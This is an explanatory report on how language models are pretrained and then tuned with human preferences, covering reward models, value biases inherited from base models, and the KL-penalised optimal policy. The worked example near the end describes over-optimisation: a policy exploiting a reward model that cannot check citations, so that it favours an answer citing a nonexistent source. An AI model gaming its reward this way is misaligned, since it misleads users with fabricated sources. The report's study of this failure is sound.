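# Two-stage training: fitting a generative model first, then learning from human preferences how to act on it

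## What are the two stages, and what does each one learn?

Two-stage training is the usual way to build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. In the first stage, pretraining, developers fit a generative model to a very large body of text. A generative model assigns probabilities to possible texts and can produce new ones. In the second stage, preference learning, they change what the model produces, using a much smaller set of human judgments about which responses are better. The best-known method for the second stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games, and it became standard for assistants after OpenAI applied it to GPT-3, its 2020 large language model.

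Text is plentiful and needs no labelling, so the first stage can be very large. But finding a sentence on a web page is poor evidence that anyone would want an assistant to write it. Human judgments provide that evidence, but developers have to pay for each one.

### Predicting the next token

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it: p(s) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × p(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × … Suppose a model assigns "The" a probability of 0.05 as an opening, "cat" 0.01 after "The", and "sat" 0.1 after "The cat". The probability of "The cat sat" is 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00005. To generate text, the program draws a token according to the probabilities, appends it and repeats.

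Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, so that the training texts receive as much probability as possible. This method, which statisticians call maximum likelihood, picks the distribution that makes the observed data most probable out of all those the model can represent. In practice, training minimises the average negative logarithm of that probability, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), explains. The logarithm turns the long product of token probabilities into a sum of penalties, one per token. The penalty is zero for a token the model predicted with certainty, about 2.3 for one it gave probability 0.1, and about 4.6 for one it gave 0.01. Nobody has to mark the model's predictions, because the text already contains the next token.

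A model lowers this penalty by bringing its probabilities closer to the frequencies in the data. Grammar, facts and habits of reasoning all affect what comes next in a text, so a good predictor has to learn a lot of each. It also learns to reproduce errors, spam and abuse about as often as they occur in the data, because the penalty doesn't depend on whether a text is true or useful.

### Likely text and wanted text

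OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) attributed GPT-3's shortcomings partly to this objective, because the model had learned to predict the next word of Internet text, while its users wanted it to perform tasks. In the paper's example, GPT-3 was given the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." It continued with more requests, starting with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old" and moving on to relativity, the big bang and evolution. The tuned model's reply began "People went to the moon".

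GPT-3's continuation is quite reasonable as a prediction. On a web page, a line like that may well be part of a list of exercises, and the most likely text after one exercise is another exercise. Nothing in the prompt indicates that it is a request from someone waiting for an answer.

The base model may already be able to give the wanted answer, though. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give GPT-3 a short piece of code and ask what one of its lists is for. In the printed example, GPT-3 produces four multiple-choice options, as an exam paper might, but it answers the question about half the time. The base model therefore already puts a good deal of probability on the right kind of response, along with other plausible continuations. A careful prompt or further training can change those probabilities.

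### From base model to assistant

The paper by Ouyang and colleagues set the pattern for later pipelines. Its product, InstructGPT, came out of five steps if one counts pretraining.

Pretraining takes in raw text and produces the base model, written π0. It uses far more data and computation than everything that follows. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of open models led by the Allen Institute for AI, describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation. One petaflop/s-day is the computation a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second.

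In the next step, supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI's contractors wrote the responses they thought a good assistant should give, and the team trained GPT-3 further on these. The set covered about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some that the contractors made up. The model still learns to predict tokens, but now in text written as an example to follow, and it ends up usually treating a prompt as a request. After one pass over the data, the model had begun to overfit, meaning that it got worse at predicting example responses it hadn't been trained on. But further passes (the team made 16) improved the ratings that people gave the model's own responses.

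Liu and colleagues explain that developers turn to comparisons instead of writing more demonstrations because good demonstrations are expensive and qualities such as tone or creativity have no single correct example to imitate. Most people also find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one.

In the third step, the model writes several responses to each prompt and a labeller ranks them, which produces a set of ordered pairs. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts with between four and nine responses each. A ranking of four contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the total is between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. Most of the responses came from the supervised model. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that the preferred response may still be wrong, since it only has to be better than the others shown.

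The fourth step uses these pairs to train a reward model, r(x, y), which takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from the supervised model by removing the layer that produces token probabilities and training the rest to score preferred responses above rejected ones. They used only 6-billion-parameter reward models, even for a policy with 175 billion parameters. The reward model also starts as a pretrained language model, so whatever the first stage got right or wrong about the world carries over into both the reward model's scores and the policy's responses.

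The last step, policy optimisation, uses about 31,000 prompts and no new human labels. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. Here the situation is the prompt x and the action is the whole response y, so a language model is already a policy, written π(y|x). After pretraining, its probabilities estimate how often a continuation occurs in text like the training data, and policy optimisation turns them into a rule for behaving. The algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), samples a response from the policy, scores it with the reward model and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable.

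Maximising the reward model's score without any constraint goes wrong, because the reward model is a rough fit to a limited set of comparisons and optimisation tends to exploit its flaws. Developers therefore keep a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the policy made right after supervised fine-tuning. For each response, training takes the log probability under the policy, subtracts the log probability under the reference model, multiplies the difference by a weight, β, and deducts the result from the score. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so the deduction is called the KL penalty. The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to the reference model and the less freely it can change to raise its score.

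Training InstructGPT on the reward alone lowered its results on several public tests of reading and translation, so the team mixed in further next-token prediction on pretraining data. The same run therefore optimised the model for both likelihood and preference, so the two stages are less separate than they appear in diagrams of the pipeline.

### What the labellers preferred

Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred responses from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT's responses 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.

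The labellers judged how well a response served the person who had written the prompt, not how much the model knew. A second group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, ranked the models in much the same way. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions, the small InstructGPT did slightly worse than an untuned GPT-3 of the same size. The comparisons also explain only part of the higher ratings, because the tuned model had first been fine-tuned on demonstrations. Ratings rose with a well-made prompt, then with fine-tuning on demonstrations, and again with reinforcement learning on the comparisons.

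### How much is left for the second stage to learn?

For the largest model, the supervised step took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, together less than 2% of the computation used in pretraining. OpenAI concluded that such a small amount of training can teach few new abilities and mostly "unlocks" ones that GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to reach by prompting. This conclusion rests on the amount of computation, which is fairly weak evidence of what the model learned from tuning.

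The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that later training only brings it to the surface. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, try to make this measurable. They define the complexity of a task, at a given level of performance, as the length of the shortest program that reaches that level. They then ask how short the program can be when it may use a model's weights. The length includes everything needed to adapt the model, such as a prompt, training examples or changed parameters. A pretrained model contains a lot of information about a task if access to its weights greatly shortens the program.

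In tests of mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following, with models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, programs as small as 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some tasks. The same researchers compared checkpoints from different points in training and found that strong performance first became possible after pretraining, but reaching a pretrained checkpoint's best performance typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, which usually means everything done to a base model, far shorter programs reached the same level.

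This supports OpenAI's reading better than the budget did. It also shows why the later training is useful, since an ability that takes a gigabyte to bring out is of little use to somebody typing a question. The true shortest program is uncomputable, so every measured length is an upper bound, and it covers only the finished program, not the work of finding it. The post-trained checkpoints had also gone through a series of steps, so the result does not isolate what preferences contributed. Critics of the hypothesis object that many tasks need a lot of fine-tuning before performance stops improving. Both sides can be right on this measure, because a short program may produce a good result while the last few points of accuracy require a much longer one.

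### Pipelines of 2025 and 2026

Developers have since added more training between the two stages. After pretraining, Ettinger and colleagues put Olmo 3 through "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens chosen for code, mathematics and general knowledge, then trained it on another 50 or 100 billion so that it could handle long documents. They included instructions and written-out reasoning in the midtraining data to prepare the model for later training. A base model of this kind has already been trained on many requests and replies, so it is further from being a plain model of the web than GPT-3 was.

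The Olmo 3 model that reasons before answering then goes through three steps. The first is supervised fine-tuning. The second is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The third is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the response, for example by matching a final number against the known answer or by running code against tests, and the result is the reward.

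The later steps have also grown. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million examples for supervised fine-tuning, a million preference pairs and 10,000 prompts for RLVR, according to Lambert. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, training the base took about 47 days and post-training about 9. Those nine days include repeated runs to find good settings, so they are not comparable with InstructGPT's 2%, but they are still a substantial amount of training. Lambert reports that the computation used for post-training has kept rising quickly, especially in reinforcement learning. Several 2026 models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, were made by training specialist models separately (nine for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4) and then teaching a single final model to reproduce what they do.

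Many teams also have another AI model make some of the judgments about which response is better, because human comparisons are slow to obtain and can cost hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. According to Lambert, it is unknown how developers of the newest models divide this work between human and AI judges.

### Which of these steps learn from preferences?

Training on human comparisons clearly counts as learning from human preferences, with or without a separate reward model. Training on AI-written comparisons belongs in the same family because the data have the same form and feed the same algorithms, but human preferences enter indirectly, through the judging model's training and the instructions people gave it. Pairs built by rule are a borderline case because no person or model compares the two responses. Lambert describes asking a model for two poems about a goldfish, one with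 every sentence starting with the letter g and one without that requirement, and then marking the first as preferred whenever the prompt includes the requirement.

RLVR falls outside preference learning because its reward records whether a response passed a check, not how it compared with another response. People still choose the tasks and what counts as passing. Like preference learning, RLVR starts with a fitted generative model and uses a much narrower signal to change how it acts. Some systems use RLVR without any preference comparisons. *Mellum 2* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding model by the software company JetBrains that was pretrained on 10.6 trillion tokens, extended to handle longer documents, fine-tuned with supervision, and then trained with RLVR. Other systems combine RLVR with preference learning. Lambert recounts that the last step of training DeepSeek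 R1, a 2025 reasoning model, used program-checked rewards for reasoning problems alongside reward models trained on preferences.

Researchers use "two-stage" in different ways. Liu and colleagues, like other statisticians, call RLHF two-stage because it first trains a reward model and then optimises a policy against it, and they call DPO one-stage because it merges those steps. Both of their stages come after pretraining. Kojic and colleagues use the phrase for supervised fine-tuning followed by RLVR. From here on, this report uses the term more broadly. The first stage is pretraining, and the second is everything that uses human judgments to change the model's outputs, so a model tuned with DPO counts as two-stage, just as InstructGPT does.

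## How are human comparisons turned into a score, and whose values does the score carry?

A labeller who compares two answers records which one is better. Policy optimisation needs more than that, because it needs a number for every response the model might write, including ones nobody has compared. Most developers get from one to the other with a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

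P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function, σ, converts any difference in score into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Elo ratings in chess work much the same way, with games in place of judgments.

### Learning a score from comparisons

Developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, as in pretraining, but the data are now the labellers' choices. For a comparison in which someone preferred response y_w to response y_l, the loss is

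loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

and training minimises its average over all the comparisons.

Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgments on answers from several language models. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer. Suppose a reward model initially scores the Zuma answer 1.5 and the Ramaphosa answer 0.5. The difference of −1 gives the person's actual choice a probability of 0.27, and the loss is 1.31. Training then pushes the Ramaphosa score up and the Zuma score down, each with a force of 1 − 0.27 = 0.73. If the scores later reach 0 for Zuma and 2 for Ramaphosa, the probability is 0.88, the loss is 0.13 and the force is only 0.12. Comparisons that the model already predicts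 with confidence therefore change it little.

The label doesn't record why the person chose as they did. They may have cared about the right name, the advice to check or simply the longer answer, and raters who can't detect an error may reward it. Which of these features the reward model learns to score highly depends on the other comparisons and on its earlier training.

The comparisons also determine only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to the scores of both answers changes nothing. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so a score of 3 on one question and 1 on another doesn't mean that the first answer is better. This doesn't harm policy optimisation, which only has to choose among responses to the same prompt. But it means that the raw scores of different reward models can't be compared, so comparisons between models have to use rankings. Christian, Kirk and colleagues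 (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten open reward models score the same one-token answers to the same question. The average score was 16.6 for one model and −30.4 for another.

Even within one prompt, a higher average score doesn't always mean more wins. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses, scored 0, 0.69 and 2.20, in which the Bradley–Terry model describes people's choices perfectly. Suppose a policy must give the worst response twice as often as the best one, as a strong pull towards a reference model might roughly require. A policy that mixes those two responses has an average score of 0.73, while one that always gives the middle response scores 0.69. Yet people would prefer the middle response to the mixture, though only in 50 comparisons out of 99.

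### What the reward model starts with

The first stage affects the score through the reward model's starting weights and through the responses that labellers compare. Both influences are already present in InstructGPT.

Liu and colleagues divide the reward model into two parts. The network turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, or features (12,288 in the largest GPT-3), and a final layer multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. If developers trained only the final layer, they would be fitting a logistic regression whose inputs are the differences between the two responses' features. The comparisons would affect only how much each feature counts, because the features themselves would be fixed by pretraining. In practice developers train the whole network, so the features can change too, but each comparison provides information only about the ways its two responses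 differ. Where the comparisons provide little information about a question, the score is likely to depend on how the network worked before this training.

Developers accept this dependence because it produces better reward models. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) compares the usual scoring design with a generative reward model, which keeps the language model's ability to predict tokens. The generative model takes the prompt, both responses and an instruction to answer "A" or "B", and its probability for "A" is used as the probability that the first response is better. Wang and colleagues trained both designs on 40,000 and on 400,000 examples from one collection. The scoring design was more accurate on new pairs from that collection, but the generative design was more accurate on RewardBench, a public test of reward models that draws on other material.

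In an added step before the preference training, the reward model learned to write pairs of responses without being told which was better. The resulting model, built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, beat an ordinary scoring model by 11.0 points on RewardBench and an ordinary generative one by 5.1. So a reward model, like a policy, benefits from learning about text before it learns about preferences. It may also pick up leanings from the text that no labeller expressed.

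### "Freedom" and "love"

In 2025, Christian and colleagues looked for such leanings in ten reward models by scoring every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 256,000 tokens for models built on Google's Gemma 2 and about 128,000 for those built on Llama 3. One developer had trained two of the models on the same preference data, but the one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "love" and the one built on Llama to variants of "freedom".

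The contrast is smaller when measured by the scores. The Llama-based model gave "freedom" 3.36 and "LOVE" 3.25, and a Bradley–Terry lead of 0.11 means winning about 53% of comparisons. Across all ten models, Christian and colleagues found that those with the same base tended to rank tokens similarly. Most of that similarity disappeared once they accounted for the models' positions on the RewardBench leaderboard, but a smaller effect of the base model remained.

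The researchers also found that common words tended to score higher than rare ones. After they controlled for how positive a word was, the effect was clear in five of the ten models on the "greatest thing" question and in eight on a question about the worst thing. They suspected that the effect came from pretraining, because next-token prediction depends on word frequency, while preference scores have no obvious connection to it. Some reward models also ranked words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals", near the bottom as answers to the "greatest thing" question. The researchers suspected that this came from the preference data, where these groups are mentioned disproportionately often in responses that raters rejected as unsafe. The models may have learned to mark down the words themselves. Unwanted values in the score can therefore come from either pretraining or preference training.

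In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the base model more thoroughly. They gave the same ten reward models 54 prompts in varied wordings, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They scored words from two dictionaries that psychologists use to measure values in text. One dictionary lists words for agency, which concerns a person's own goals and abilities ("success", "skills"), and for communion, which concerns relationships with others ("friends", "love").

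When prompted for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the models were prompted for the worst thing. The effect was medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43), meaning the group averages were about four tenths of a standard deviation apart. The reversal matters because a model that simply scored certain words highly regardless of the prompt would have ranked them higher in both cases. In the second dictionary, which covers five moral themes, only words about care reversed as expected. Words about authority, loyalty and sanctity showed the same difference between the two families on both kinds of prompt, so those results are hard to interpret as differences in values.

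The researchers also looked at the ten highest-scoring tokens in each model's whole vocabulary. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. Communion words therefore outnumbered agency words in both families, but by a wider margin in the Gemma-based models.

### Tracing the difference to the base models

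If the reward models inherited this difference, it should also appear in the language models they came from. Christian and colleagues took 82 nouns that are single tokens for both Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and ranked them by the probability each model gave them as the next token after the prompt. For the best thing, Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. Both results held for the instruction-tuned versions and for the pretrained versions they were tuned from.

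They next searched the shared vocabulary for the largest differences between the two models, without choosing any words in advance. One can treat the difference between two models' log probabilities as a kind of reward, which says how training would have to change Gemma's output to turn it into Llama's. The trouble is that the largest differences often involve junk. If Gemma gives a meaningless token a probability of one in a trillion and Llama gives it one in a billion, the log difference is 6.9, although neither model will ever produce it. So the researchers multiplied each difference by the average of the two probabilities:

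score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is the token's probability under Gemma and q is its probability under Llama. The junk token's score drops to almost zero. A word with probability 0.5 under Gemma and 0.1 under Llama scores about −0.48. To check the measure, the researchers trained a version of Gemma to answer such prompts with ten words about authority, and the measure recovered all ten.

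Out of 85,517 shared tokens, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" ranked second to last, ahead of only a formatting symbol. The researchers repeated the comparison for every pairing of instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21, and the gap generally grew with model size.

### Can enough comparisons remove the difference?

The ten public reward models differ in more than their base model, so Christian and colleagues trained their own to isolate the base model's effect. They started from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, and used the same data, settings and Bradley–Terry loss for both. They trained on the Skywork set of about 77,000 comparisons and on samples of 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from Unified Feedback. They saved each model every 1,000 steps and used it to score its whole vocabulary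 again.

On the Skywork data, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four saved versions, and then stayed roughly constant for the rest of training. The words that moved most went in the expected directions. The Gemma-based model raised "choice" and lowered "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised "families" and lowered "decision". Training on the comparisons moved both models towards a similar ranking, but they stopped converging before their rankings matched.

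More data helped reduce the difference between Llama and Gemma, and the choice of dataset mattered little. In these runs, reducing the difference took about 100,000 pairs or more. That is a modest number by industry standards, since even InstructGPT used more. A developer with that much data may well remove this particular difference.

Two further results make it harder to rely on that. In an exploratory run, the researchers added a third base, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, which leaned even further towards communion than Gemma. Its gap didn't narrow during training on Skywork and, if anything, widened, and it was still there after about 100,000 pairs. The public reward models from the developer behind the first "freedom" and "love" example also still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. But that developer had used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate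 text, which may also have preserved its leanings, so this second result is weak evidence about ordinary training.

The size of the effect in a commercial system is uncertain. The controlled runs used models of 2 and 3 billion parameters and a technique called LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Training every weight might erase more. The models also started from instruction-tuned versions, so some of what persisted could come from Meta's, Google's or Alibaba's tuning. For Llama and Gemma, pretraining is the more likely source because the pretrained models show a matching pattern.

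One-word answers are also a narrow test. The 2025 study found similar patterns in high-scoring answers of several tokens, but few people ask an assistant for the greatest thing ever, and preference datasets probably contain few relevant comparisons. The base model may have much less influence on questions that labellers judge often. Other values that preference data rarely cover could be more persistent than agency and communion, the only two followed through training. Christian and colleagues conclude that work on a model's values should begin in pretraining, for instance with the choice of text. But they didn't train a policy on any of these scores, so their results don't show how much of the difference would reach a finished assistant.

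### Value trade-offs in the policy

At about the same time, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied the policies themselves in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*. They trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each of two preference datasets with both PPO and DPO, giving eight combinations. UltraFeedback contains AI judgments that emphasise following instructions, truthfulness and honesty, while Anthropic's HH-RLHF contains human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness.

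Their test came from research on politeness. In a typical story, someone has baked a cake and asks an expert how it tasted. The model learns how many stars out of five the expert would really give it, and chooses what the expert would say from eight options, such as calling the cake amazing or not amazing. Murthy and colleagues then fitted a formula in which the appeal of each option is a weighted sum of three things:

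U = ω_inf × U_inf + ω_soc × U_soc + ω_pre × U_pre

The first term measures how well the listener could work out the true rating from the remark. The second measures how good a rating the listener would infer, and so how kind the remark is. The third measures how well the remark conveys the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The fitted weights, ω, describe how a model trades off these aims.

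The largest changes came in the first quarter of preference training. As their contents would suggest, UltraFeedback led to more weight on information and HH-RLHF to more on kindness. But Qwen put more weight on information than Llama did under both datasets and both methods, and training didn't close the gap. The choice of data had an effect, but each model's starting point largely determined how its values changed. Christian and colleagues found the same early movement and incomplete convergence in reward models.

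The PPO runs all used the same reward model, ArmoRM, which is built on Llama 3 and is one of the ten that Christian and colleagues examined. Because the runs shared a reward model, the lasting difference between Qwen and Llama must have come from the policies' starting weights. The first stage thus affects an assistant through both the policy and the reward model, and replacing one leaves the other's influence in place.

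In one exception, PPO brought all four combinations of model and dataset to a similar projected balance between honesty and kindness, about 0.7 on a scale where 1 is fully informative. Under DPO, Qwen went almost to 1 and Llama stayed lower. The shared reward model may be the reason, though the experiment wasn't designed to test that. Each run also made only one pass over the preference data, and both models were already instruction-tuned. Murthy and colleagues therefore say only that the base model and its pretraining data "may have an outsized impact".

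### Who wrote the responses being compared?

In the experiments by Christian and colleagues, every base model learned from the same fixed set of comparisons. Developers who collect new comparisons usually sample the responses from their own model, as OpenAI mostly did for InstructGPT. The base model then influences which responses labellers judge, which can change the score even if the labellers' opinions stay the same.

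Munos and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry model can only describe preferences that form a consistent ranking, because it gives each response a single score. A group may not have a consistent ranking, even if each member does. Suppose one person ranks three responses C, A, B, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them A, B, C. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no set of scores can reproduce the majority's preferences.

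The training loss still produces scores. Munos and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the scores correctly predict how often each response wins against responses drawn from the model that supplied the comparisons, so a response with a higher win rate gets a higher score. Suppose that model writes A and B 45% of the time each and C 10% of the time. Counting a response as winning half the time against itself, A wins 56% of its comparisons, C wins 50% and B wins 44%, so A gets the highest score. If the model instead writes B and C 45% of the time each and A 10%, B gets the highest score and C the lowest, even though the three people's opinions are the same.

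If single scores accurately describe people's choices, this dependence disappears, at least with unlimited data on the same range of responses. If they don't, Munos and colleagues prove that some other mix of those responses would lead to different scores. The proof doesn't give the size of this change for real labellers and text, and they don't measure it. How often people have circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, is a long-standing question.

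Disagreement among raters can also make the highest-scoring response unstable. In another of their examples, three groups with conflicting preferences are almost equal in size. A slight change in the groups' sizes moves the top score from one response to another, and a policy that simply maximised the score would switch completely. Whose values such a policy follows would then depend on small chance differences in who was recruited.

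Munos and colleagues propose replacing the score with a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates the probability that a person would choose the first. It can represent circular preferences, and with unlimited data its estimate for a pair doesn't depend on how often the pair came up. With limited data, it will be less accurate on kinds of response that are rare in its training data. Munos and colleagues then look for a policy whose responses win at least half the time against those of any other policy. Game theory calls this a Nash equilibrium, and in the example with three groups, the policy gives each response about a third of the time.

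The difference between a reward model and a preference model matters most when developers repeatedly collect comparisons and optimise the policy. After each round the policy writes different responses, and a reward model fitted to the old ones becomes less reliable, which is one way over-optimisation arises. Munos and colleagues argue that developers then have to learn the reward model again from new comparisons, but that they could keep a preference model and add the new data to it.

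## How are the pretrained model and the score combined into one policy?

At the start of policy optimisation, developers have two numbers for any response y to a prompt x: its probability under the reference model and its score from the reward model. The usual objective combines them. Training looks for the policy π with the highest value of

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π0)

The objective is the average score of the policy's own responses, E[r(x, y)], minus the KL penalty. Here π0 is the reference model, but the mathematics is the same if π0 is a base model that has not been fine-tuned.

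Developers use the penalty partly because reward models make mistakes, but they would need something like it even with perfect scores. Without it, the best policy always gives the single highest-scoring response to a prompt, so someone who asked for a story ten times would get the same story ten times. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this distribution collapse and lists several tasks, including translation, summarisation and dialogue, in which researchers had seen models trained for reward alone become repetitive and less fluent.

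### Deriving the best policy

The objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, leaving x out of the notation, it is a sum over all possible responses:

J(π) = Σ π(y) × [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π0(y))]

Taking −β outside the sum turns r(y) into −r(y)/β, which is the same as −log exp(r(y)/β). The logarithms then combine:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) × log[π(y) / (π0(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The product π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) is almost a probability distribution, except that it doesn't add up to 1. Dividing it by its sum, Z = Σ π0(y) exp(r(y)/β), fixes that:

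π*(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Putting Z × π*(y) back in place of the product gives

J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the last term depends on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt does not change the policy, because the rescaling cancels it. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

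Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because it is a sum over every text the model could write. PPO moves the policy towards π* by trial and error, and DPO uses the formula for π* in a way that avoids computing Z.

### The base model as prior, the reward as evidence

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the probability of the evidence if that possibility were true, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Korbak and colleagues point out that π* has the same form, with the pretrained model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence.

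If the score is the log probability that a text is acceptable and β is 1, the tuned model is exactly the pretrained model conditioned on the text being acceptable. Suppose the pretrained model writes a certain reply with probability 0.02, and that reply has a 0.5 chance of being acceptable. Dividing the product, 0.01, by the overall chance that the pretrained model's replies are acceptable gives the probability that the tuned model writes that reply. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) extends this into a general account of alignment, in which RLHF is one of several ways to train a model towards a chosen target distribution.

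This view distinguishes choosing a target distribution that doesn't describe what people want from failing to reach the target in training. Korbak and colleagues also use it to argue that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for tuning language models, because maximising reward without the penalty produces a degenerate policy, while some methods that minimise a divergence without being reinforcement learning work about as well as RLHF. Both descriptions lead to the same optimum, though, so the argument is mainly about which one explains the method's success.

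The Bayesian interpretation fits an ordinary reward model less exactly, because a Bradley–Terry score isn't the log probability that a text is acceptable. The interpretation also doesn't explain how developers should choose β, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. With β = 0.25, exp(r/β) is exp(r) raised to the fourth power, which amounts to counting the same evidence four times.

### A worked example

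Suppose someone asks when a bridge opened, and the model can give only three answers. The most common one is vague, the second most common gives the year, and a very rare one gives the year and cites a source.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Policy at β = 1 | Policy at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.700 | 0 | 0.457 | 0.004 |
| Year | 0.299 | 1 | 0.530 | 0.091 |
| Year and source | 0.001 | 3 | 0.013 | 0.905 |

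At β = 1, the rewards multiply the three probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 20.1. The products are 0.700, 0.813 and 0.020, and dividing them by their sum, 1.533, gives the policy. The sourced answer becomes 13 times as likely but remains rare. At β = 0.25, the multipliers are 1, 54.6 and about 163,000, so the policy usually gives the sourced answer.

β makes such a difference because the objective subtracts β times the KL divergence from the score. A policy that always gave the sourced answer would score 3, but its KL divergence would be log 1,000, or 6.9. At β = 1 its objective would be −3.9, compared with 0.43 for the best policy. At β = 0.25 the penalty shrinks to 1.7, leaving 1.27, close to the best possible value of 1.30.

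Now suppose that the cited source doesn't exist. The reward model couldn't check the citation and gave the answer a 3, but the answer deserves 0. The policy's true average quality is then the probability of the plain answer with the year. It rises from 0.30 under the reference model to 0.53 at β = 1 and 0.67 at β = 0.5, then falls to 0.09 at β = 0.25. The average score from the reward model rises throughout, from 0.30 to 2.81. This is a small example of over-optimisation, in which moderate optimisation improves the policy despite the reward model's mistake, but heavy optimisation leaves it worse than the reference model.

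### How errors carry over

Dividing the formula for one response, a, by the formula for another, b, removes Z. Taking logarithms then gives a simple rule:

log[π*(a) / π*(b)] = log[π0(a) / π0(b)] + [r(a) − r(b)] / β

For any two answers, the log odds under the policy are the log odds under the reference model plus the difference in reward divided by β. If b is k times as likely as a under the reference model, a is more likely under the policy only when its reward is higher by more than β × ln k. In the example, the vague answer is 700 times as likely as the sourced one under the reference model. The sourced answer becomes more likely under the policy only if its reward is higher by more than 6.55 at β = 1, or 1.64 at β = 0.25.

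Under this rule, lowering β amplifies errors in the score but not errors in the reference model. A score that is 3 too high multiplies an answer's odds by about 20 at β = 1 and by about 163,000 at β = 0.25. An error in the reference model's odds changes the policy's odds by the same factor at any β, and only a difference in reward can offset it. Suppose the reference model is 50 times as likely to give a false answer as a true one, and the reward model scores the true answer higher by 2. At β = 1, the policy is still almost 7 times as likely to give the false answer. At β = 0.25, it is about 60 times as likely to give the true one. A lower β also makes it easier for an incorrect score to override a reference model that is right.

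If the reward model gives two answers the same score, the best policy keeps their relative odds the same as in the reference model, however small β is. The best policy therefore leaves unchanged any false belief that raters can't detect and the reward model doesn't penalize.

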